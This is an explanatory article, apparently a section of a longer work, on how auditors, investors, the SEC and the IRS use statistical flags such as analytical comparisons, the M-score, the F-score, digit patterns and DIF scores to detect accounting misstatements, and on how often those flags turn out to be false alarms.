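| $100,000 | $500,000 | 50% | Almost none | Almost all |
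| $100,000 | $335,500 | 5% | Under 0.1% | 98% |

A flag can be worth following up even if it is usually wrong. If a miss costs ten times as much as an unnecessary inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misstatement is above one in 11, or about 9 percent. A flag that is right 46 percent of the time therefore easily justifies some questions, although it would be a poor basis for an accusation. The flags in the second row of the table are only just above the threshold.

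People often choose a threshold without weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses. Taylor argues in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* that accounting researchers typically give far more weight to avoiding false alarms than to avoiding misses, and that this imbalance limits the use of their results outside research. An auditor who adopted researchers' customary 5 percent limit on false alarms would accept whatever miss rate came with it.

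### How many errors the tests catch

The best-known evidence from actual audits is *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* (1982), in which Robert Hylas and Robert Ashton examined 281 errors that required adjustments to the accounts on 152 audits. They recorded what first alerted the auditor to each error. Analytical procedures first alerted auditors to about 27 percent of the errors, and discussions with the client first alerted them to many others.

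This was encouraging for the accounting firms, because a comparison is much cheaper than checking invoices. Messier pointed out in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* that competition for clients was forcing firms to find more efficient methods. Unless the new methods detected errors as well as the old ones, the firms would have to accept more risk.

But 27 percent is a share of the errors that auditors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. If the same audits contained another 281 undetected errors, analytical procedures would have signaled only about 14 percent of the total. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright) identifies this as a basic weakness of such studies, which assume that detected errors are representative of all significant errors. Auditors also tend to make comparisons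 early, so the studies credit these procedures with catching some errors that a later test would have caught anyway.

The study also can't show how many differences auditors investigated without finding an error. Many of the errors came from inexperienced staff, weak knowledge of accounting, or sales and costs recorded in the wrong period. The detection rate for fraud could well be lower, because a manager who deliberately misstates an account has a reason to make the figures look normal, while the people who made these mistakes usually didn't.

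Simulations avoid the problem of unknown errors. The researcher starts with accounts assumed to be correct, adds an error of known size to some of them, and counts how often a test flags the altered and unaltered accounts. James Loebbecke and Paul Steinbart used this method in *An Investigation of the Use of Preliminary Analytical Review to Provide Substantive Audit Evidence* (1987) and found that simple comparisons of annual figures were generally poor at detecting material errors. This fits the wage and revenue examples, since a material error is small relative to an annual total.

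More sophisticated methods did somewhat better. William Kinney's *Attention-Directing Analytical Review Using Accounting Ratios* (1987) used one company's data to examine whether the pattern across several ratios could help find errors. In double-entry bookkeeping, an error usually affects at least two accounts. A fictitious credit sale, for example, raises both revenue and the amount customers owe, so two modest changes together may reveal more than either alone. In *A Simulation Study of the Relative Effectiveness of Alternative Analytical Review Procedures* (1986), W. Robert Knechel also got better results from regression than from simpler rules.

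Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, later ran their own simulations, which broadly supported the earlier results. More random variation in the data made errors harder to detect, but a more detailed model of how the company's transactions arise appeared to partly offset this effect.

The simulations are good evidence about which methods work better, but weaker evidence of the detection rate an auditor should expect, because the researcher decides how large the errors are and how predictable the business is. The 1980s studies also predate the detailed electronic records that many auditors now have.

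### The M-score

Investors and regulators usually see only a company's published accounts, so they can't build a monthly expectation for its wages. Researchers have developed scores that combine several warning signs from those accounts. The best known is the M-score, which Messod Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, introduced in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). Beneish compared 74 companies that had manipulated their earnings with 2,332 others, and estimated how strongly each of eight measures separated the two groups. Most of the measures compare this year with last year, and a value of 1 means no change.

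| Input | Why it might matter | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid customer bills relative to sales | The company may have invented sales or recorded them early | 0.920 |
| Decline in gross profit margin | A weakening business gives managers a motive | 0.528 |
| Share of less tangible long-term assets | The company may be recording costs as assets | 0.404 |
| Sales growth | Managers may feel pressure to keep growth going | 0.892 |
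| Slowdown in depreciation | Writing assets off more slowly raises profit | 0.115 |
| Selling and administrative costs relative to sales | Rising overheads may indicate a weakening business | −0.172 |
| Debt relative to assets | Lenders' conditions may give managers a motive | −0.327 |
| Accruals (roughly, profit not yet received in cash) relative to assets | Accruals are easier to manipulate than cash | 4.679 |

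To get the score, the user multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.840. The weights on overheads and debt are negative, although the reasons for including them imply positive weights. Neither measure contributed much to the model.

A company with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48, which corresponds to a probability of manipulation of about 0.7 percent. If sales grow by 40 percent, customers' unpaid bills rise by 30 percent relative to sales, and accruals equal 5 percent of assets, the score rises to about −1.61 and the probability to about 5 percent. An honest company that is growing fast and giving its new customers longer to pay could easily have the same figures.

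Whether this company gets a flag depends on the cutoff, which Beneish varied with the cost of missing a manipulator relative to that of a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is −1.49 and the company passes. At 20 or 30 times, the cutoff is −1.78 and the company gets a flag. At 40 times, the cutoff is −1.89. Among the companies Beneish used to build the model, lowering the cutoff from −1.49 to −1.89 reduced the share of manipulators missed from 42 to 24 percent but raised the share of other companies flagged from about 8 to 17.5 percent.

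A fairer test uses companies whose data was not used to build the model. With the middle cutoff, the score flagged about half of the manipulators in this group and about 7 percent of the other companies. If 70 companies in 10,000 manipulated their earnings, which is close to the rate Beneish assumed, the score would flag about 35 manipulators and 695 other companies, or roughly 20 false alarms for each correct flag. The test group contained only 24 manipulators, so the detection rate is uncertain.

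Accountants still recommend the score. The firm Meaden & Moore, for example, presents it as a quick way to assess the likelihood of manipulation. It is suitable for that as long as users remember that most of the companies it flags are probably honest.

### The F-score

Patricia Dechow and colleagues developed a similar measure, the F-score, in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011), using data on companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of misstating their accounts. The basic version has seven inputs, including accruals, changes in inventory and in customers' unpaid bills, and whether the company has recently issued shares or debt. The score is the company's estimated probability of misstatement divided by the average probability, so a score of 2 means the estimated probability is twice the average.

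This scale is easy to read, but a score of 2 can sound more alarming than it should. In the researchers' data, only about one set of annual accounts in 270 was a known misstatement, so a score of 2, or twice the average probability, still means a chance of less than 1 percent. With a cutoff of 1, the model flagged about 69 percent of the misstated accounts and about 36 percent of the rest, or roughly 140 false alarms for each correct flag. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more misstatements.

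Both scores come from American data and may work less well elsewhere. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023) tested them on local companies and re-estimated their weights, but its sample included only 23 manipulators. Samples this small are typical because few companies commit a large accounting fraud and get caught.

### When false alarms cost more than the frauds caught

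Beneish and Patrick Vorst later examined whether such scores are worth using. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2022), they compared seven models by subtracting the cost of wrongly flagging honest companies from the benefit of catching frauds. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud caught. Newer models nearly doubled the M-score's success rate, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, but they also flagged many more honest companies.

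At that ratio, a model pays for itself only if catching one fraud is worth more than the cost of 100 false alarms. If an auditor spent an extra $50,000 on each flagged client, for example, the false alarms would cost over $5 million per fraud caught. Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too costly for auditors, even among companies where misreporting was more likely.

The results were better for investors and regulators. For investors, the M-score provided a net benefit, as did the F-score at higher cutoffs. An investor who wrongly avoids an honest company's shares can usually buy others, while one who holds shares in a fraudulent company may lose most of the investment. Several models were also worthwhile for regulators, who can investigate only a limited number of companies however many a model flags. Beneish and Vorst also estimated that a wrongly suspected company loses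 relatively little market value. They based this on cases in which the regulator refused a Freedom of Information Act request, because a refusal can reveal that an investigation is under way.

Beneish has an obvious interest in a comparison that favors the M-score. But false alarms greatly outnumbered frauds for every model in the study, which agrees with the calculation for the F-score above. The results were similar when the researchers used corrected accounts instead of fraud cases.

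Some of the apparent false alarms are probably frauds that nobody has discovered. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If a model flags hidden frauds as often as known ones, an apparent ratio of 100 false alarms to one correct flag would really be about 33 to one. A flagged company would still most likely be honest.

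## What happens after a figure is flagged

An investor who sees a high F-score can sell the shares without learning whether the company's accounts were wrong, but an auditor who finds a large difference has to investigate because they must give an opinion on the accounts. This follow-up often takes much longer than the comparison that prompted it and consists mostly of asking questions and reading documents.

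### From the flag to an answer

Under the current Australian text of ISA 520, published by AUASB, an auditor who finds a significant difference must ask management about it, obtain evidence relevant to the answers, and perform other procedures as necessary.

The American standard, AS 2305, also mentions reconsidering the expectation. This is a sensible first step because a wrong input is easy to find, and there is no point in asking management about a gap that the auditor created. However, the auditor could keep adjusting the expectation until the gap disappears. A reasonable safeguard is to correct only mistakes that the auditor would have corrected even if doing so widened the gap, and to keep the original calculation on file.

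The auditor then asks management for an explanation. It helps to ask someone close to the work, such as a warehouse manager, and not to mention the size of the gap. A finance director who knows that $900,000 is unexplained can offer reasons that add up to that amount.

An explanation is of little use until the auditor estimates how much of the difference it accounts for. A fall in fuel prices could account for $50,000 or $5 million, depending on how much fuel the company buys. The auditor also needs evidence independent of the person who gave the explanation, such as a signed contract or a supplier's statement. If the unexplained part of the difference still exceeds the threshold, the auditor tests the account in other ways, usually by examining individual transactions.

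### A gap in the delivery costs

Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier examples pays an outside haulier for deliveries and reports delivery costs of $6.2 million for the year. The auditor expected $7.4 million, based on 37,000 orders at the haulier's rate of $200 each. The reported figure is $1.2 million lower than expected, which exceeds the $400,000 threshold. Understating a cost overstates profit, so the auditor has good reason to investigate the difference.

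The auditor rechecks the expectation and finds that customers collected 1,500 of the orders themselves, so the haulier made only 35,500 deliveries. Those should have cost $7.1 million, which reduces the difference to −$900,000.

The finance director explains that the company negotiated a lower rate in the autumn. When the auditor asks for details, the director adds that the rate fell from $200 to $170 per delivery on 1 September. The haulier made 12,000 deliveries from September to December, so the new rate would have saved $360,000. Even if the director is right, $540,000 remains unexplained.

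The auditor now reads the signed contract and asks the haulier directly for a statement of the year's deliveries. The lower rate began on 1 October, and the haulier made 9,000 deliveries after that date. The saving was only $270,000, so the unexplained difference grows to −$630,000.

Costs that look too low suggest a missing bill, so the auditor reads the invoices that arrived in the first weeks of the new year. The auditor finds one from the haulier for $527,000, covering 3,100 deliveries in December, which the company had wrongly recorded as a cost of the new year.

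| Step | What the auditor learned | Difference still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | The company reported $6.2 million against an expected $7.4 million | −$1,200,000 |
| Recheck the expectation | Customers collected 1,500 orders | −$900,000 |
| Put a number on the explanation | The new rate would have saved $360,000 | −$540,000 |
| Corroborate | The contract and the haulier's statement support only $270,000 | −$630,000 |
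| Test later invoices | The company left out a $527,000 bill | −$103,000 |

The remaining $103,000 is below the threshold, so the auditor can accept it. The $527,000 is a misstatement, and the auditor knows its size from an invoice. The original comparison had suggested an error more than twice as large.

The misstatement is above performance materiality ($500,000) but below materiality ($700,000). The auditor asks the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the auditor considers whether the misstatement matters when added to any other uncorrected errors. The auditor doesn't yet know whether anyone held the invoice back on purpose. A clerk may simply have recorded it on the day it arrived.

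If the auditor had found nothing in the later invoices, $630,000 would have remained unexplained. It could have been a misstatement, or the auditor's expectation could have been wrong in a way the auditor had not noticed. An auditor who runs out of useful tests may have to qualify the opinion for lack of evidence, which is different from reporting that the accounts are wrong.

### What a comparison cannot settle

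ISA 520 currently lists what the auditor must do about a difference, but not what that work must establish. The 2026 draft would add the goal of determining whether a misstatement exists. AUASB says that a separate standard, ISA 450, then covers whether the misstatement is material.

AUASB staff had described the March version as a duty to establish whether a *material* misstatement exists. The August wording appears stricter, because an auditor could not end an inquiry just by deciding that any error would be too small to matter. The draft would also require auditors who find an odd result during planning to consider whether it changes their view of the risks. The IAASB (2026) aims to complete the final standards in the last quarter of 2027. With the proposed delay of at least 18 months, they would probably not apply to accounting periods that begin before mid-2029.

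The draft also keeps the rule that substantive analytical procedures alone are not enough to address a significant risk, even when they produce no flag. AS 2305 contains a similar warning. This limit affects most audits, because auditors normally presume a fraud risk in revenue and must treat fraud risks as significant.

The collapse of WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows the reason for the limit. Its largest expense was the fees it paid other networks to carry calls. Between 1999 and early 2002, WorldCom understated these costs by more than $7 billion. The *Report of Investigation* (2003), by Dennis Beresford, Nicholas Katzenbach and C. B. Rogers, who investigated the fraud for the company's board, describes how it was done. False entries held the costs at about 42 percent of revenue, when the true share would typically have been above 50 percent.

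Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, relied heavily on comparisons with earlier periods, which showed nothing unusual because WorldCom's managers had in effect produced the figure Andersen expected. Testing the entries behind the total would have been much more likely to expose the fraud, because many of them had no proper support.

An auditor who suspects fraud has further duties under a revised standard, ISA 240, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* requires the auditor to understand every instance of fraud or suspected fraud, and only then to set aside those that are clearly inconsequential. The partner in charge is responsible for evaluating the effect on the rest of the audit. The revised standard also prohibits procedures biased toward evidence that supports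 or contradicts management. In the delivery example, an auditor who looked only for proof of the new rate would have stopped after finding the contract.

### Explanations that are true but too small

For *Audit Analytical Procedures* (1996), Eric Hirst and Lisa Koonce interviewed 36 auditors from the six largest accounting firms of the time. The auditors commonly asked the client to explain an unexpected change, and often judged the answer by whether it fit what they already knew about the business. They tended to look for supporting evidence when they were relying on the comparison that flagged the change as audit evidence, but less so during planning.

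Urton Anderson and Koonce's *Evaluating the Sufficiency of Causes in Audit Analytical Procedures* (1998) reports an experiment in which auditors considered an unexpected change in an account and a plausible explanation from the client. They were prone to accept an explanation that was too small to account for the change, but those who calculated its effect were better at noticing the shortfall.

This mistake is easy to make because the explanation may be true. The furniture maker did negotiate a lower rate, and the signed contract proves it. An auditor could confirm this and close the file with 70 percent of the $900,000 gap unexplained.

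Researchers have tested remedies besides calculation. In *Explanation and Counterexplanation During Audit Analytical Review* (1992), Koonce found that auditors who wrote down why a suggested cause might be right became more convinced of it, and that writing down why it might be wrong weakened this effect. An auditor who documents only the case for management's explanation may therefore become too confident in it.

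In *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills* (2015), David Plumlee, Brett Rixom and Andrew Rosman tested a short course that taught auditors to list many possible causes of an odd result, then eliminate those that did not fit all the facts. Auditors who learned both skills were more likely to settle on the correct cause than those who learned only to list causes.

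All these experiments used written cases whose answers the researchers knew. An auditor on a real engagement has a deadline and must keep working with the finance director whose explanation is in doubt. Putting a number on each explanation still seems the best of the remedies, because it takes a few minutes and another auditor can check it.

Inspectors have seen similar failures in actual audits. The PCAOB's *Report on the PCAOB's 2004, 2005, 2006, and 2007 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2008), which covers the largest US firms, describes auditors who did not investigate significant differences, or who relied on management's explanations without corroborating them. These findings do not show how common the problem is, since the PCAOB chooses many of the audits it inspects because they look risky. Inspectors also depend mainly on the audit file, so they may criticize an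 auditor who did the work but failed to record it.

### The cost of finding nothing

A thorough auditor will often investigate a correct figure. In the earlier example with 2,000 accounts, 95 of the 175 flags were false alarms, so if the auditor investigated every flag properly, about 54 percent of the inquiries would confirm what the company reported. Each of these inquiries takes hours that the budget may not allow for, and may irritate the client.

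In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and colleagues asked experienced auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had noticed an inconsistency in a client's figures and spent extra time investigating it. The inquiry was justified by what the subordinate knew at the time. In some versions of the case it uncovered a misstatement, and in others the client's figure proved correct. The auditors gave lower ratings when the inquiry found no misstatement, even though the subordinate had behaved equally well. This is an *outcome effect*, in which people judge a decision by its result rather than by whether it was reasonable.

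Ratings in an experiment are not the same as pay or promotion, but if supervisors behave this way in practice, their staff have a reason to accept the first plausible explanation, the weakness that Anderson and Koonce found. An auditor who asks no questions also avoids most of the blame, because the misstatement may never be discovered.

The outcome effect has proved difficult to remove. Having the subordinate consult the supervisor before doing the extra work did not eliminate the penalty. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* (2019), Brazel and other colleagues found the effect again and tested another remedy, which did not work. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (2022), Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer found that rewarding an auditor for a justified inquiry that turned up nothing did not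 reliably encourage skepticism afterwards.

A firm could instead have supervisors record, before anyone knows the result, whether a flag justifies an inquiry, and use that record in the evaluation. This suggestion might work no better than consultation did.

### Too few fours

Unlike an auditor, a regulator usually starts with published figures. If it can legally demand the underlying documents, it can use them to investigate a statistical oddity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this with a pattern that researchers had found in one digit of published figures.

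Listed American companies usually report earnings per share in whole cents. Zicklin School of Business' *Don't Fear the Four* gives the example of a company that earned 13.4 cents a share, which rounds down to 13, whereas 13.5 cents would round up to 14. If the company has 100 million shares, it needs only $100,000 of extra profit to report the additional cent, less than 1 percent of what it earned. Managers who want to round up therefore need the least extra profit when the tenths digit is a 4.

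Company announcements do not show this digit, so the researchers calculated it from each company's earnings and number of shares, as Advisor Perspectives' *Quadrophobia* (2010) describes. Each digit should appear about 10 percent of the time, but among companies that analysts follow, a 4 appeared in only 7.9 percent of results, according to BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018). The researchers named the pattern "quadrophobia".

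Nadya Malenko, Joseph Grundfest and Yao Shen published the final version of the study as *Quadrophobia* (2022). They scored companies on their history of avoiding fours and found that the score helped predict later corrections to the accounts, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits. The avoidance of fours was stronger where executives' pay depended more closely on the share price, and especially strong where rounding up let the company meet analysts' forecasts.

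The pattern also grew stronger when analysts began to follow a company and weaker when they stopped, according to AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number*, a consultancy's account of the study. This is fairly good evidence that pressure to meet forecasts causes at least part of the pattern, since a fixed feature of a company, such as its industry, would not change when analysts started or stopped following it.

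The study does not show that any particular company cheated. Managers must estimate many costs, such as losses from customers' unpaid bills, and can legitimately choose a figure within a reasonable range. An earlier version of *Quadrophobia* acknowledged that the pattern may result from proper accounting.

Chance is another problem when the statistic is applied to one company. If the digits are random, a company has about a 12 percent chance of reporting no fours in 20 quarters (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Among 4,000 honest companies, almost 500 would report none in five years.

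A longer record is stronger evidence. AlixPartners reports that the computer maker Dell had no fours from its stock market listing in 1988 until 2006. The chance of this happening by luck over about 72 quarters is roughly one in 2,000, so among 4,000 honest companies with equally long records, about two would still match Dell.

Dell later corrected several years of its accounts. In 2010, it settled SEC charges that it had misled investors, in part by using hidden reserves to reach its quarterly targets. But the SEC was investigating Dell before the study appeared, so the statistic did not lead investigators to the company.

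### From the digit to the accounting entries

The study attracted the SEC's attention. The agency's economists repeated parts of it and got similar results, according to press reports cited by AlixPartners. BloombergQuint reported that by June 2018, enforcement officials had asked at least 10 companies about adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share. The SEC later called this work its EPS Initiative. It has not published the formula it uses to select companies, so it is unclear how much missing fours affect its choices. AlixPartners suspects that the agency also looks for companies that just meet forecasts for several quarters and then report a sharp drop.

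The first two cases ended in settlements in September 2020. One concerned Interface, a carpet manufacturer in Georgia. SEC investigators found that the company had made manual adjustments without proper support when preparing its quarterly results in 2015 and 2016, often when internal forecasts showed that earnings would fall short of analysts' estimates. Some adjustments reduced the amounts recorded for managers' bonuses and stock-based pay, which increased profit.

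Interface agreed to pay $5 million. Its former chief financial officer, Patrick Lynch, agreed to pay $70,000, and its former chief accounting officer, Gregory Bauer, $45,000. None of the three admitted or denied the findings.

The other case involved Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank group, which paid $1.5 million. Fulton had recorded an allowance that reduced the value of its rights to service mortgages, although the method described in its filings did not support one. Its reversal of the allowance in mid-2017 added a cent to earnings per share in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have missed analysts' estimates.

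At least three more companies settled over the next few years:

- Healthcare Services Group paid $6 million in 2021 for recording the expected costs of lawsuits too late.
- Rollins, a pest control company, paid $8 million in 2022 over unsupported reductions in its reserves.
- Gentex, which makes car mirrors, paid $4 million in 2023 over a change to the amount it had set aside for bonuses.

The SEC based each of these cases on specific accounting entries, and could often identify who had ordered them, so it did not have to use a missing digit as proof. The entries in the first three cases were not necessarily material by size alone, but AlixPartners explains that the SEC considered them material because they allowed a company to meet or exceed the analysts' estimate, sometimes by a single cent.

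Outsiders cannot calculate how often the SEC's flags were right, because the agency announces its sanctions but not how many companies it screened, questioned and then cleared. The five settlements could have come from 10 inquiries or from several hundred. Because all five companies settled, no court has tested the evidence against them.

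## How the IRS scores tax returns and what its audits find

The IRS's selection of cases is much better documented than the SEC's. An IRS staff member described how the agency built the DIF score, and government inspectors have published the results of the audits that followed.

According to Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, IRS staff around 1960 chose returns by reading them. The agency then programmed computers to apply the same criteria, but the computers selected far more returns than it could audit. Next it ranked returns by the number of criteria they met. This worked better, but it gave a trivial warning sign as much weight as a serious one and could count the same problem twice if it produced two signs. The DIF score, which the IRS phased in between 1969 and 1971, uses weights calculated from actual audits.

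### Two groups of audited returns

The IRS calculates the score with a *discriminant function*, a type of formula that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed in the 1930s for assigning an item to one of two groups. To build one, the IRS needs returns whose correct tax it already knows, so it uses a random sample that examiners have audited in depth. It divides these returns into a low-change group, where the audit changed the tax by little or nothing, and a high-change group, where the taxpayer owed substantially more.

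The IRS originally left some returns out of both groups. Returns with a moderate tax increase looked like a mixture of the two groups, and later tests confirmed that their scores fell in between. Returns from people who had overpaid had no common pattern, and their scores were spread across the range. Administrators later found it politically unacceptable to ignore overpayments, so the IRS began grouping returns by the size of the tax change in either direction. Hiniker expected this to make the formula somewhat less efficient.

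Each class of taxpayer has its own formula. The classes depend mainly on income and on whether the person has a business or a farm. The IRS once tested a single formula for everyone, according to *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, 1979), an evaluation that the agency commissioned from government mathematicians. That formula would have selected mainly high-income returns, which take longer to audit, so the IRS would have audited fewer people overall and almost nobody with a modest income. Separate formulas avoid this, but they make scores from different classes impossible to compare.

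### From a reported amount to points

Hiniker explains the next step with invented figures for one line of a return. The IRS divides the possible amounts into zones, then compares how often high-change and low-change returns fall into each zone.

| Amount reported | High-change returns | Low-change returns | Ratio | Points at a weight of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
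| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251–300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376–450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Over $450 | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Of the high-change returns, 20 percent reported between $201 and $225 on this line, compared with 8 percent of the low-change returns. The *likelihood ratio* is 20 divided by 8, so an amount in this zone is 2.5 times as common among returns that needed a large correction as among low-change returns. A ratio below 1 means the amount is more common among low-change returns. In this example, small amounts are generally more suspicious than large ones, as they might be on a line where people report income.

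The ratios put very different items on one scale, including dollar amounts that are enormous for a few taxpayers and items that are not amounts at all, such as the region where someone filed. Ratios can also capture irregular patterns that a formula multiplying the dollar figure by a constant could not. In the table, for example, amounts just over $200 are more suspicious than amounts under $100. The IRS found that about ten zones were enough for most amounts, because finer detail in the sample was largely due to chance.

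The IRS could simply add up the ratios for all the lines, and Hiniker thought that this would classify returns reasonably well. But some lines carry overlapping information. If people who overstate their gifts to charity usually overstate their travel costs too, adding both ratios in full would count much of the same evidence twice. The discriminant function therefore gives each line a weight that allows for the overlap:

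score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the ratio for the zone that contains the taxpayer's amount, and w is the weight of that line. In Hiniker's example the weight is 2.0, so a taxpayer who reports $210 gets 2.0 × 2.5 = 5 points. The IRS calculates the points in advance and stores them in a lookup table, like the last column above, so the computer only has to find the right row for each line and add up the points.

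Suppose the formula has one other item, the filing region, with a weight of 1.0. Hiniker's invented ratios for regions run from 0.47 to 2.25. A taxpayer who files from the most suspicious region and reports $210 scores 5 + 2.25 = 7.25. One who files from the least suspicious region and reports $400 scores 0.80 + 0.47 = 1.27. For the actual formulas, the IRS removed the least useful items until removing another made a difference, which usually left 10 to 15.

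A return can score high without containing an error. The $210 may be exactly right, and it earns 5 points only because such amounts were common on returns that needed a large correction. The score is also not a probability. In the audited samples, low-change returns usually outnumbered high-change returns by about three to one. At that ratio, 20 of 100 high-change returns and 24 of 300 low-change returns would fall in the $201–225 zone, the most suspicious row of the table. More than half of the returns in that row would therefore need little or no correction.

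### A second formula for the highest scores

The IRS can audit only a small share of returns, so the ranking matters mainly among those with the highest scores. But the first formula was strongly influenced by the many ordinary returns in the sample, which the IRS would never audit. The agency therefore scored the whole sample, discarded roughly the lower half and fitted a second formula to the rest. This improved the ranking among the highest scores by about 10 to 15 percent. The IRS needed only the second formula in practice, because it ranked the top returns in the same order as the two formulas together. A third round might have helped a little, but too few low-change returns were left to build another formula.

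The IRS then tried the score on 13,000 unreviewed returns from an earlier year. It selected returns by score (taking the top 10 percent), by the original criteria, by the number of criteria met, and by having staff read them. Examiners audited every return that any method had selected, and the score was the best at finding large tax changes. The comparison was fair because all four methods chose from the same returns. Hiniker does not report how large the score's advantage was.

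### How the score compares with chance

Hoffman and colleagues reproduce an IRS comparison of three ways to choose returns: at random, by DIF score, and by a perfect method that would always find the returns with the largest tax changes. The IRS calculated the average tax change per return for each.

| Class of taxpayer | Share audited | By chance | By DIF score | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
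| No business, low income | 1.3% | $36 | $230 | $745 |
| No business, medium income | 1.5% | $93 | $802 | $1,800 |
| No business, high income | 11.7% | $2,178 | $9,460 | $15,312 |
| Business, low income | 2.0% | $230 | $940 | $3,265 |
| Business, medium income | 2.4% | $345 | $2,755 | $5,512 |
| Business, high income | 12.6% | $1,662 | $5,781 | $10,590 |

Returns chosen by score yielded between three and nine times as much as returns chosen at random, but only 29 to 62 percent of what a perfect method would have yielded. No formula could close this gap completely, because two identical returns can have very different audit results if only one taxpayer has receipts for a large deduction.

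The score was much worse at ranking the most suspicious returns. Hoffman and colleagues measured how closely the ranking by score matched the ranking by tax change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Depending on the class, the result ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 across all the sampled returns, and from 0.13 to 0.43 among those with scores high enough for an audit. Such figures usually fall when a comparison covers only a narrow range of scores, but these are still low.

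A similar dispute arose 40 years later. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, divided the audited returns in each of 11 classes into 20 bands by score. Its report *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) shows that the top band produced the most additional tax per return in only two classes. The IRS objected that TIGTA had looked only at the top 2 to 3 percent of scores and had not compared these returns with any whose scores were too low for selection.

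This objection is largely right, and the test was also severe, because the top band had to beat 19 others, which would happen by luck in about one class in 20. In one class, the average additional tax nearly tripled between the lowest band and the highest, from $3,921 to $11,151, but in another it fell from $3,610 to $2,933. The score seems to separate suspicious returns from ordinary ones well, but in some classes it is a poor guide to which suspicious returns are worst.

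### The reader between the score and the audit

This weakness matters less because a high-scoring return has traditionally gone first to a human reviewer, who marks the parts that an examiner should check. Reviewers sometimes see evidence that the formula doesn't use, such as an attached document that justifies a large deduction. In its guidance, the IRS warns reviewers that the items they find significant may have played no part in the score.

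Many returns that pass this review are never audited. In fiscal 2016, the IRS closed 11,212 of the 37,236 DIF returns intended for its field agents without examining them, according to TIGTA. In about three quarters of these cases, the agents had no time. The agency gives DIF audits whatever time remains after its other programs. It does not track the scores of the returns that staff drop, so it can't tell whether they drop the right ones.

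Reviewers are not very consistent, either. In *Predictors of Unreported Income*, Cyr, Eckhardt and colleagues (2002) had 11 experienced agents read the same 400 returns and pick those likely to have unreported income. Unknown to the agents, half of the returns were in the top 2 percent on a related score for unreported income, and half were in the bottom 50 percent. A majority of the agents picked 141 of the 200 high-scoring returns and 41 of the 200 low-scoring ones.

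The same agents later read the returns again with fuller files, and this time a majority picked 122 and 40. Individual agents changed their minds more than these totals suggest. Of the returns an agent picked at least once, the agent picked only 54 percent both times. The new information probably explains many of the changes. The score and the agents often agreed, but nobody audited the returns for this test, so it doesn't show whether either was right.

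The IRS has since automated much of this work. A model now suggests the three issues most worth examining on individual returns with high DIF scores, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025). The IRS made the change partly because employees had reached different conclusions about the same returns. It compared the model with manual review in a controlled pilot before adopting it, and moved 14 reviewers to auditing. The examiner and a manager can still drop the model's suggestions or add their own.

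In most other IRS uses of AI to detect tax evasion and fraud, an official also decides whether to pursue a case after the computer supplies a score or recommendation, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). One exception is a system that pauses a refund when it detects possible identity theft, before any employee has looked at the return.

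### What a no-change rate measures

Inspectors often judge these methods by the *no-change rate*, the share of completed audits that leave the return as filed. In its 1999 report, GAO compared the results of about 1.07 million audits of returns the IRS received between 1992 and 1994. In these audits, examiners met taxpayers and went through their books.

| Why the IRS chose the return | Audits | No-change rate | Average additional tax recommended |
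|---|---|---|---|
| DIF score | 631,118 | 26% | $2,883 |
| Special projects | 132,774 | 19% | $3,772 |
| Referrals | 103,628 | 16% | $10,091 |
| Questionable tax preparer | 89,938 | 15% | $1,999 |
| Manual selection | 61,366 | 28% | $2,924 |
| Other reasons | 51,341 | 16% | $2,843 |

Referrals, which come from other parts of the IRS and from bodies such as state tax agencies, look much better than the score. They led to fewer audits that ended without a change and more than three times as much recommended tax. Among the 1992 returns, referrals produced more tax per audit than the score in all ten income and business classes, so the difference was not because the IRS received referrals mainly about rich people.

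However, these figures do not show that the score was poor, because IRS policy allowed local offices to use another source only if it looked more promising than continuing with DIF returns. Referrals can also include information from outside the return, while the score uses only what the taxpayer reported. Good referrals were also in limited supply, and officials told GAO that local offices might not find any more returns that were better than the DIF ones. The score did well in the comparison with chance, which is a fairer test.

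The IRS also collects less tax than its audits recommend. For the 1992 returns, GAO estimated that the IRS collected 57 percent of the tax recommended in DIF audits but only 35 percent in audits from other sources. Together, the audits from other sources recommended about two and a half times as much tax per audit as DIF audits, but at these collection rates they brought in only about one and a half times as much. GAO could not determine why the rates differed.

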